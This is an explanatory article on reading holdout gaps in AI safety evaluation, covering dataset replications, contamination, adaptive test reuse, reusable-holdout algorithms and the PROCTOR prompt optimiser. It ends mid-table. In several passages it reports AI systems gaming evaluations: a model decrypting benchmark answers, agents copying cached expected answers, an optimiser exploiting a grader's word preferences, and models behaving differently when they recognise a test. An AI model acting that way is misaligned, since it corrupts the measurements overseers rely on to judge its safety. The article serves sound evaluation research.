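# Holdout gaps in AI safety evaluation: how to read the difference between a development suite and a frozen suite

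## What a holdout gap is and what it is made of

A holdout gap is the difference between an AI system's score on the test cases its developers used to improve it and its score on a separate set of cases they kept out of that work. Developers use the gap to check for overfitting, which is improvement on particular test cases that does not carry over to new cases of the same kind. They often also cite a small gap as evidence that a system will behave safely elsewhere. However, the gap has several causes, and their effects can cancel one another.

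### What a safety evaluation scores

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for designing, running and reporting such tests, distinguishes safety evaluations from capability tests. A safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, based on whether its response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Some inputs are openly dangerous, such as a request for instructions on self-harm. Others have a harmless purpose but a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. In both cases, the grader must decide whether the model did the right thing.

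A chatbot can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that measures the balance between these two failures. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Other evaluations score how AI agents behave while doing a task. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. From here on, a score is the share of cases that a system handles correctly, so this result is a score of 92%.

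Anthropic uses these numbers to judge whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards should accompany it and what the next round of safety training should address. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations, and it says the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a dangerous release, while an overly strict test can lead to needless restrictions.

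### Development suites and frozen holdouts

Suppose a team is building a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It collects 200 test questions, some from people who want to hurt themselves or others and some from ordinary patients, and describes a correct response to each. These questions are a development suite, the test cases a team examines and uses to improve its system. The team runs the chatbot on the suite, reads the failures, rewrites the chatbot's instructions or adds training examples, and runs the suite again. If the score rises, the team keeps the change. Engineers call this hillclimbing. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes a tool that automates the process. The tool makes a single change, measures the effect, and sets some examples aside to detect overfitting.

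Teams work this way because otherwise they would learn about failures from users, but the development score gradually stops being a fair measurement. A team can distort the score crudely, by writing an instruction that fixes one test question and nothing else, but simply choosing the best-scoring version also distorts it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the instructions on the same 200 cases. Every version would handle exactly 80% of all such questions in the long run, and each version's failures fall at random among the cases. Some versions will score higher by luck, and the best of the 20 will score about 85% on average. The team will reasonably keep that version, even though it will still handle only 80% of such questions in the long run.

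A frozen holdout is a test suite that the team fixes in advance and keeps out of tuning to check the development score. In the example, the lucky version would go back to about 80% on a holdout of similar questions. Keeping the cases out of tuning prevents the team from choosing changes for their effect on those cases. Fixing them in advance prevents the team from dismissing cases as badly written after seeing the system fail them. Both protections wear off if the team repeatedly scores the holdout and uses the results to guide its next change, because the holdout then becomes, in effect, a second development suite.

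The holdout gap is the development score minus the holdout score. A positive gap means that the system did worse on the holdout.

### The three parts of the gap

Each suite is a finite sample of the cases that its builders could have included. Let S be the development suite and H the holdout. Let D be the whole population of cases that S represents, and D′ the population that H represents. Write A(S) for the system's score on S, A(D) for the score it would get on every case in D, and so on. Adding and subtracting A(D) and A(D′) then splits the gap into three parts:

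A(S) − A(H) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(H)]

The identity holds for any numbers. It comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which states it for the error rates of image classifiers. With scores instead of error rates, the signs reverse, so a positive term makes the holdout look worse.

A(S) − A(D) is the adaptivity gap, which combines the effect of tuning the system to the development suite with that suite's sampling error. It includes the five points of luck in the example, and would include any gain from memorised test answers. Sampling error is present because S is a sample, so even an untuned system would score a little above or below its true rate on D. Tuning then pushes the gap upward.

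The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the part that comes from differences in the kind or difficulty of the cases. It is positive if the holdout's population is harder for this system and negative if it is easier. Larger suites do not shrink it, since it compares whole populations. It is also difficult to rule out by argument because, as Recht and colleagues observe, researchers typically lack a precise definition of either population, and collecting a dataset involves many design choices. Even choices that look trivial can matter. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, relabelling the options from (A) to (1) or adding a space before the answer could change accuracy by about 5%. Two suites with the same questions but different formatting could therefore show a gap of that size without any overfitting.

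The last term, A(D′) − A(H), is the holdout's sampling error, which is due to chance alone as long as nothing about H has influenced the system. With 200 cases in each suite and a true success rate of 90% on both populations, chance typically moves the difference between the two scores by about three points, so a reported gap of one or two points may be only noise. A confidence interval around each score makes this visible. Scores also vary between repeated runs, and Martin lists ambiguous tasks and graders that score identical output differently among the usual causes.

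The team observes A(S) and A(H) and nothing else in the equation. It has one known difference and three unknown parts.

### How the parts cancel, and how they mislead

After weeks of tuning, the medicines chatbot scores 92% on the development suite, but it would score only 86% across all questions of that kind, so tuning has inflated the score by 6 points. The team took its holdout from the logs of an earlier product, and those questions are 5 points easier. Martin warns that cases drawn strictly from user traffic may skew easy, because people tend to try what they expect to work. The chatbot scores 91% on the holdout, which hides 5 of the 6 points of inflation. The team reports a gap of 1 point and wrongly concludes that it has hardly overfitted.

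The opposite case is also easy to construct. A second team tunes less aggressively, and its development score of 90% is also its true rate on questions of that kind. A poisoning specialist wrote the team's holdout and filled it with subtle and ambiguous cases, and the system handles 72% of them. None of the 18-point gap is overfitting. The table shows both cases, with sampling error set to zero to keep the arithmetic clear.

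| | Easier holdout | Harder holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Development score, A(S) | 92 | 90 |
| True rate on the development population, A(D) | 86 | 90 |
| True rate on the holdout population, A(D′) | 91 | 72 |
| Holdout score, A(H) | 91 | 72 |
| Adaptivity gap | +6 | 0 |
| Distribution gap | −5 | +18 |
| Holdout gap | 1 | 18 |

A reader who ranked the two teams by their gaps would be wrong about which one overfit more. The practical consequence is worse for the first team. If its future users ask questions like those in the development suite, the chatbot will mishandle 14 in every 100, rather than the 8 or 9 its two scores suggest.

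Picking holdout cases because today's model fails them makes the result even more lopsided. Martin advises against this because the suite then reflects one model's weaknesses rather than what is hard or valuable in the application. Martin suggests instead choosing cases that a person judged hard for a reason they can state beforehand, and sampling tasks from the setting where the system will operate.

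One score on each suite is not enough to separate adaptivity from distribution, as Recht and colleagues note for a single model, but scores for a second system help. Suppose the first team had also run its chatbot before tuning and scored 80% on the development suite and 85% on the holdout. Its gap would have gone from −5 points to +1. Tuning would have raised the development score by 12 points but the holdout score by only 6, and the 6-point difference would be overfitting. If the second team's untuned system had scored 75% and 57%, its gap would have been 18 points from the start, and the whole 15-point improvement would have carried over to the holdout. This method assumes that the difference in difficulty changes the tuned and untuned versions' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true. It is still much better than using the gap alone, and it requires one extra run on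 each suite.

### Three claims that rest on a small gap

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis proposes reading safety evaluations as laboratory scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A valid result can still fail to support a broader claim. For example, a drug that slows the growth of two lung cancer cell lines may do nothing to a third, and may not work in a living body. *Declare and Justify* (2024) similarly argues that AI developers should state and justify the assumptions behind any safety plan that relies on evaluations. For a small holdout gap, those assumptions depend on which of three claims the developer wants to make.

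The most modest claim is that the system did not memorise the development cases. Memorised answers raise the score on S but don't help with unfamiliar questions, so memorisation should open a gap. This inference requires a holdout that is unfamiliar to the system and, for the reason just given, no easier than the development suite. If H contains close copies of cases in S, the memorised answers work on both suites. Contamination is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. When both suites have leaked in this way, both scores rise and the gap stays small. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw. If the task was in the training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory, and the test no longer measures the ability to discover new flaws.

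A frozen suite can still leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, reach the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. A model can come across them there during the test. In some runs Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

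A stronger claim is that the system handles new cases of the same kind. The relevant evidence is the holdout score rather than the gap, because a system that scores 60% on both suites has a gap of zero but fails two cases in five. The holdout score supports the claim only if H is a fair sample of that kind of case and large enough for chance not to matter much. The grading also has to be right. When Anthropic ran a test of social bias called BBQ, some of its models got a bias score of exactly 0, meaning no bias. Staff took this for progress until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions, which they were not. A model that declines to answer would get the same perfect score on any holdout built the same way, and the gap would be zero.

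The claim that matters most to the public is that the system will be safe in use. Let U be the population of situations that the system will meet after release. The difference between the holdout score and the score in use is

A(H) − A(U) = [A(H) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(U)]

The holdout gap does not include the last term, the distance between D′ and U. A developer with very large suites and no overfitting could reduce the gap to zero and still learn nothing about that distance. The claim therefore needs separate evidence that the holdout resembles real use, including use by people who deliberately search for failures. It also needs to account for severity, because the share of cases handled correctly gives a mildly unhelpful answer and a lethal one the same weight unless the grader distinguishes them.

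Safety in use also requires the system to behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, and no choice of test cases can guarantee this by itself. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" for the consistency that would make it harmless. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model is more careful whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises both suites, both scores are too high by a similar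 amount, so the holdout gap does not show the inflation.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised the same difficulty about an Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Nostalgebraist asked whether a company that released a deceptive model, mistakenly believing it had checked enough, wouldn't publish a report much like this one. The writer did trust the model to some extent, partly because of direct experience with it after release.

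## Earlier evidence from image recognition and prediction contests

Much of the evidence on holdout gaps comes from image recognition and prediction contests, where many people tuned systems against the same test cases for years. Some researchers checked for overfitting by making a new version of a well-known test and scoring existing systems on it. Others kept the old test and worked out how often people could reuse it before its scores became unreliable. Safety teams can now use both methods.

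### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For almost a decade, researchers published classifiers that scored higher and higher on the same test images, and they commonly used those images to adjust their settings too. If reuse causes overfitting, it should have appeared here, so Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

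For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new pictures from the same larger database and matched the search keywords behind each class. Two of them labelled the pictures under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr and collected pictures uploaded in a similar period. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the pictures that showed the named object. The new CIFAR-10 set held 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set held 10,000, enough to limit sampling error to about one point in either direction.

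Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives four examples.

| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest-scoring | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Highest-scoring | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

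A drop of this size looks like overfitting, but the pattern across classifiers points the other way. The later classifiers came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have hurt them most. They lost less than the earlier ones, and the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A classifier with 70% accuracy on the original images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a classifier with 80% would get about 68.6%. Ten points of progress on the old test corresponded to about eleven on the new one, a slope of about 1.1. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. If the progress had consisted of fitting the old test images, the slope would have been below 1. This extends the comparison of a tuned and an untuned system to dozens of systems. As the researchers acknowledged, the slope would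 not change if tuning had widened the gap between old and new scores by the same number of points for every classifier.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they showed that a small change in how images are selected can produce that difference. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr pictures, all correctly labelled, using each picture's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who select it as showing the named object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that matched the original images' selection frequencies, fell by 3.2 points on the version that required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and rose by 2.1 points on the version that used the most frequently selected pictures in each class. The choice of selection rule therefore moved the gap by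 about 14 points and changed its sign.

### How noisy matching made the new images harder

The version with matched frequencies was supposed to be as difficult as the original, so the large drop in accuracy on it was puzzling. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching process.

Recht and colleagues estimated each picture's selection frequency from about ten workers, then chose new pictures so that their estimates had the same distribution as the originals'. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had estimates between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. The average selection frequency was 73% for the new set and 71% for the original, so the new pictures seemed, if anything, slightly easier.

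An estimate from ten workers is noisy, however, and the noise affected the two groups differently. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered their images for high selection frequency, while the new Flickr pool still held many confusing pictures. If a picture from each group has an estimate of 0.75, the Flickr picture is more likely to be a mediocre one that the workers happened to favour, and the ImageNet picture a good one that they happened to underrate. Matching the estimates therefore pairs harder Flickr pictures with easier ImageNet ones, even though the estimates are right on average.

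Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, so no analysis of that record can tell them apart, but ten more flips would.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. It assumes that n workers judge each picture, and that selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β in the Flickr pool and α + 1 and β in the original images. The matched set is then a mixture, with weight n/(n + α + β) on the original distribution and (α + β)/(n + α + β) on the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the mixture is 71% original distribution and 29% unfiltered pool. Adding workers reduces the unfiltered share but never brings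 it to zero.

To test the explanation, the team showed each picture from both sets to 40 new workers. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared two points higher, was 4.5 points lower. Because the team had changed some working conditions, such as how workers were screened, it also reanalyzed the original data. When it repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from about 12 points to 14, as it should if the explanation is right.

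They then corrected the drop in stages, starting from an average of 11.7 points:

- Reweighting the new images to match the remeasured frequencies of the original ones left 5.7 points.
- Estimates from 40 workers are still noisy. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, left 4.6 points.
- Modelling the true frequencies directly, with the noise built into the model, left 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way.

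Selection bias therefore explains about 8 of the 11.7 points. The other 3.6 could come from further differences between the images, noise missing from the model, or overfitting to the original test, and the data are not enough to separate these causes.

The correction also weakened the argument from the slope. Engstrom and colleagues estimated the ImageNet slope at 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 afterwards, with an uncertainty of 0.09. After the correction, a one-point gain on the old test corresponds to a gain of roughly one point on the new images, rather than more. That is still evidence against heavy overfitting, but at the lower end of the range, 0.92, about 8% of each gain would be specific to the old test.

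A safety team can easily make the same mistake. Suppose it asks three people to rate the difficulty of each candidate prompt, then picks holdout prompts whose ratings match those of the development suite. If the candidate pool is harder on average than the development suite, the holdout will be harder too, and the team will mistake the difference for overfitting. To catch this, the team needs to collect new ratings for both suites after selecting the holdout.

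### A language-model test matched for difficulty

GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suspected that copies of it had reached the training data of many language models. They commissioned a replacement, GSM1k, from human writers who worked without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with a specified number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 initial problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8k.

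The team then compared the difficulty of the two sets. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Another 19 people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem among four GSM8k problems and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. The GSM1k problems were therefore about as hard as the GSM8k problems, and perhaps slightly easier, so the distribution gap could not easily explain a drop in score.

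Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. In the Phi and Mistral families, almost every size and version did worse. The leading models of mid-2024, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters, so a drop did not mean that a model had merely memorised answers.

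To see whether contamination explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. One of the most overfit models, specialised for mathematics, assigned it a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8k examples in the training data. The researchers suggest that overfitting can also arise indirectly, when developers collect training data that resembles a benchmark or choose the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

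GSM1k therefore limits how far the ImageNet result generalises. Most of the image classifiers learned from a fixed set of training images, while developers of language models choose their own training data, including for safety training, and can make it more like a test, deliberately or not.

### What repeated scoring can do to a holdout

Writing a new test takes a lot of work, so teams usually reuse the same holdout. The damage depends on whether earlier scores influence later versions of the system.

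Suppose a team writes k versions of a chatbot before scoring any of them, and that its holdout is a random sample of n cases. For a single version, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true rate by more than ε. The chance is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k versions misses by that much is at most k times larger, or 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives the error bound that holds for all k versions at once:

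ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 cases, 100 versions and a 5% risk, ε is 0.064, so the team can be 95% confident that all 100 scores are within 6.4 points of the truth. Because k appears inside a logarithm, even 10,000 versions would raise the bound to only 8 points.

The calculation assumes that no version depends on the holdout cases. Adaptive reuse, in which earlier holdout scores guide later changes, breaks this assumption. The worst-case error is then of the order of √(k/n), which is 0.32, or 32 points, for the same 100 versions and 1,000 cases. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how fast the worst-case error grows, but the 32 points are not a prediction of the actual error.

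Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that produces this growth. Imagine a contest with 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers.

1. The contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses. Each list scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less.
2. The contestant keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and discards the rest.
3. For each question, the contestant takes the majority answer among the lists that remain.

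Each surviving list agrees with the hidden answers more often than chance, by about 1.3 percentage points on average. A majority vote combines these small advantages, because the lists' random errors partly cancel while their shared lean towards the right answers remains. The final list scores about 57% on the hidden answers but 50% on any new questions, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject. The table compares the attack with the two formulas for 1,000 cases.

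| Scored versions, k | Error bound if fixed in advance | √(k/n) | Approximate gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 32 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 100 points | 21 points |

The attack gains less than the ordinary error bound allows with few versions, but about three times as much with 1,000. An honest team wouldn't submit random guesses, but it can accidentally accumulate luck in much the same way if it tries 100 changes to a chatbot's instructions, keeps every change that raised the score by a case or two, and combines them all.

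### Algorithms that limit what a holdout reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed putting an algorithm between the team and the holdout. Their reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, needs a threshold, such as one point, and a budget for the number of times it may reveal a disagreement between the two suites. For each version, it works as follows:

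1. Compute the score on the development suite and on the holdout.
2. Add random noise to the threshold and check whether the difference between the scores exceeds it.
3. If it does not, report the development score. The team learns only that the two suites roughly agree.
4. If it does, report the holdout score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

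The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person in it. The noise keeps any single test case from having much influence on the answers, so the team cannot gradually fit its system to particular cases. The number of versions that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number of them overfit.

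The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a team wants each holdout score to be within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, adds noise on a scale of one point and allows ten revealed disagreements. Dwork and colleagues prove that either of two sample sizes is sufficient, and the simpler one comes to 40,000 cases here. The method may work with fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover a safety suite of several hundred prompts.

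A stricter rule works better for small suites. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that whoever keeps the holdout should answer only "pass" or "fail". If a team submits versions until one passes and then stops, every answer before the last is a fail. The team could in principle have written the whole series of versions in advance, so the logarithmic bound for versions fixed in advance applies even though the team was reacting to results. However, the team never learns how close it came to passing, and the protection weakens if it keeps submitting after several passes.

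Blum and Hardt's own algorithm, the Ladder, was designed for public rankings, where contestants expect to see a number. It publishes only clear improvements:

1. Score the new version on the holdout.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed margin, round the new score to a multiple of that margin and publish it.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best score again.

With a margin of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many versions people submit, so they have few opportunities to learn from small fluctuations. For k versions and n cases, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this is about 23 points for 100 versions and 1,000 cases, not much better than the 32 points given by √(k/n). The advantage is clearer with 1,000 versions, where the figures are 24 and 100 points.

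The margin is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically, based on the cases where the new system and the previous best differ. If they differ on 40 of 1,000 cases, the margin is about six cases, and the new system must get at least seven more cases right than the previous best before the reported score rises. In a simulation of the random-guess attack, this version kept the bias small. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest, the rankings barely changed. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder algorithm that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

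### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, show the usual effect of reusing test cases rather than the worst case. Kaggle divides each contest's test cases into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score after each submission, and the private scores decide the winner after the deadline. In most contests the division is random, so the two parts contain the same kinds of cases and the distribution gap is close to zero. The difference between the two scores is therefore a fairly clean measure of overfitting, cleaner than a rebuilt test can provide.

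*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little or no sign of substantial overfitting. Among the top submissions, where tuning should have had the most effect, overfitting was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had an identifiable cause. In one contest about brain recordings, the organisers divided the cases by person instead of at random, which created a distribution gap. Others had very small tests, such as one with 400 public and 100 private cases. The paper concluded that differences between test populations may be a more pressing problem than test reuse.

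Individual contestants can still overfit badly if they tune their entries to the public ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public ranking by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on old Kaggle contests, compares the agents with the private rankings because some human submissions had overfitted the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, although both can vary considerably.

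Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that so much reuse does so little harm because the systems people submit resemble one another. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. If the classifiers had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%.

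If a test happens to contain many images that suit one classifier, it also suits similar classifiers, so scoring 100 close relatives gives far fewer than 100 separate chances of a lucky result. By the ordinary calculation, a test with 50,000 images can score about 257,000 classifiers fixed in advance and keep every score within one point of its true value. Taking similarity into account raises this number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues regard similarity as one explanation among several. Blum and Hardt offer another, noting that people who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it.

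### Whether the reassurance extends to safety suites

Part of this evidence applies to AI safety evaluation. Two versions of a chatbot that differ by a sentence in their instructions will usually succeed and fail on the same prompts, so chance should raise or lower their scores together, as it does for similar classifiers. Mania and colleagues left open whether the effect exists outside image classification, but such small changes are a favourable case for it. A safety team that scores a few dozen such versions and sees only the total scores faces little risk from reuse alone.

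The difference in size is more serious. For 100 versions fixed in advance, the error bound is 0.9 points with 50,000 cases, 6.4 points with 1,000 and 14 points with 200. The formula overstates the error for systems that score near 100%, because their results vary less, but the ratio between the errors of large and small suites remains. A safety suite with a few hundred cases is closer in size to the exceptional Kaggle contests than to the typical ones, and even a random split may not measure the gap precisely enough to be useful.

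Neither the bounds nor the Kaggle results cover adversaries, who deliberately search for failures. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests, both on the holdout and in the long run, with no overfitting. Someone who tries 300 different requests, each with an independent 1% chance of success, still has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Someone who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

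For the bounds, the most important difference between a Kaggle contest and a safety evaluation is what developers see. A Kaggle contestant sees only a total score, which for 1,000 cases has 1,001 possible values and carries at most about ten bits of information. A safety team often sees the result of every case, which can carry up to 1,000 bits, and the transcripts then show why each failure happened. If the contestant with the random guesses could see which answers were wrong, they could reverse those answers and score 100% on the second attempt, instead of submitting 100 lists and taking a majority vote.

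Similarity between versions does not prevent this. Suppose a chatbot fails 12 of 200 holdout prompts, and the team reads the 12 failures and adds an instruction for each. The new version passes all 200, raising the score from 94% to 100%. The two versions still agree on 94% of the prompts, so Mania and colleagues would count them as very similar. The instructions may have taught the chatbot something general about dangerous requests, or they may work only for those 12 prompts. The holdout can no longer show which is true, so the team needs prompts whose results it has not yet seen.

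## Prompt optimisation with nineteen held-out cases

A team can avoid patching individual holdout failures by hiding them from everyone who writes changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, an automated system that works this way. It rewrites the prompts of AI agents that review contracts, check documents against compliance policy and rate code. The main evidence that its improvements carry over to new cases comes from 19 held-out cases, few enough to work through by hand.

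### How the PROCTOR loop works

PROCTOR first runs the agent on a whole suite. It then divides the cases once into a training set, which serves as the development suite, and a holdout with about the same ratio of passes to failures. An AI agent called the Orchestrator runs the tests and holds all the files. Three other language-model agents diagnose failures, write edits and review them, without tools and without access to the holdout. A round goes as follows:

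1. The Critic reads the current prompt and the failed training cases, and diagnoses the cause.
2. The Optimizer drafts a small edit to the prompt, based on the diagnosis.
3. The Orchestrator runs mechanical checks. For example, it rejects an edit that adds more than one worked example.
4. The Teacher reads the edit and judges, among other things, whether it states a general rule or memorises a case.
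5. If the edit passes both reviews, the Orchestrator applies it and reruns the suite. It keeps the edit only if the training pass rate has not fallen.
6. The Orchestrator records the holdout pass rate, a single number, without reading which cases failed.

A mechanical rejection overrides the Teacher's approval, because Wahi does not trust a language model with the final decision. In about fifty rounds, the Teacher approved six edits that lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. The holdout score is not used to choose edits, so scoring the holdout repeatedly causes little of the damage described in the previous section.

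Hiding the holdout does not help against faults that affect both suites equally. In one case, the Optimizer found that a grading model favoured certain words and told the agent to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. This trick opens no gap between the suites, and neither does a leak of both. Leaks also occurred in early runs, when agents with file access found cached results and copied the expected answers, so they passed all 47 cases on a suite where they otherwise passed 32. They also passed a badly written case that no honest analysis could pass, which exposed the copying. Wahi now recommends planting such cases, called canaries, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

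### Nine training cases and two held-out cases

The largest suite has 100 cases about editing contracts, with 81 in the training set and 19 in the holdout. Optimisation raised the training pass rate by 11.1 points and the holdout pass rate by 10.5. Wahi writes that such near-identical gains are "unlikely to be coincidence" and calls this the only result in the work that supports a claim of generalisation.

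These percentages mean that the agent passed only nine more of the 81 training cases (11.1%) and two more of the 19 held-out cases (10.5%) than before. These are net gains, so the held-out gain could be three new passes and one new failure. The calculations below assume the simplest possibility, two new passes and no new failures.

Each of the nineteen held-out cases changes the holdout score by 5.3 points, so the close match between the training and holdout gains depends on a single case. If the optimised prompt had passed one fewer case, the holdout score would have risen by 5.3 points, about half the training gain. If it had passed one more, the score would have risen by 15.8 points, nearly one and a half times the training gain.

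The new prompt fixed two of the 19 held-out cases, so its true fix rate on similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% (one in 77) to 33.1% (about one in three). This range is the exact 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Clopper-Pearson method. It includes every true rate that gives at least a 2.5% probability of two or more fixes and at least a 2.5% probability of two or fewer.

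A sign test checks whether the edits had any effect. It ignores the 17 cases whose result stayed the same and assumes that, if the edits did nothing, each changed case was equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Two changed cases would then both be gains a quarter of the time and both be losses a quarter of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.5. With no losses, the holdout would need six gains, a rise of about 32 points, to bring the p-value below the usual 0.05. The nine training gains would give a p-value of 0.004, but the Optimizer wrote its edits to fix those cases, so that p-value is not evidence about new cases.

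Wahi also reports that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case. Both gains are larger than that, which makes them somewhat more convincing than the sign test suggests, and the edits probably did fix something in the holdout. However, the reruns used the same cases, so they cannot show what would happen with 19 different ones. Wahi says none of the paper's results should be read as statistically significant.

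It is harder to tell how much of the improvement carries over. If the edits fix one new case in nine, as they did in training, the chance of the observed result, exactly two gains in 19 cases, is 29%. If they work only half as well and fix one in 18, the chance is still 20%. The result is therefore only 1.4 times as likely under full transfer as under half. The parallel rise is reasonable evidence that some of the improvement carried over, but very weak evidence that all of it did.

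Wahi is much more cautious about the other suites, where the holdout has four to eight cases and one case changes the score by 12 to 25 points. Wahi calls such a score "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". PROCTOR skips the holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases. The 19-case holdout is an exception to the paper's specification, which limits holdouts to eight cases.

PROCTOR warns of overfitting when the training pass rate rises from one round to the next and the holdout pass rate does not. With only nineteen held-out cases, this will often happen without any overfitting. The table shows how often it happens for edits that fix the same share of cases in both sets and break none.

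| Share of cases the edits fix | 8 held-out cases | 19 held-out cases | 100 held-out cases |
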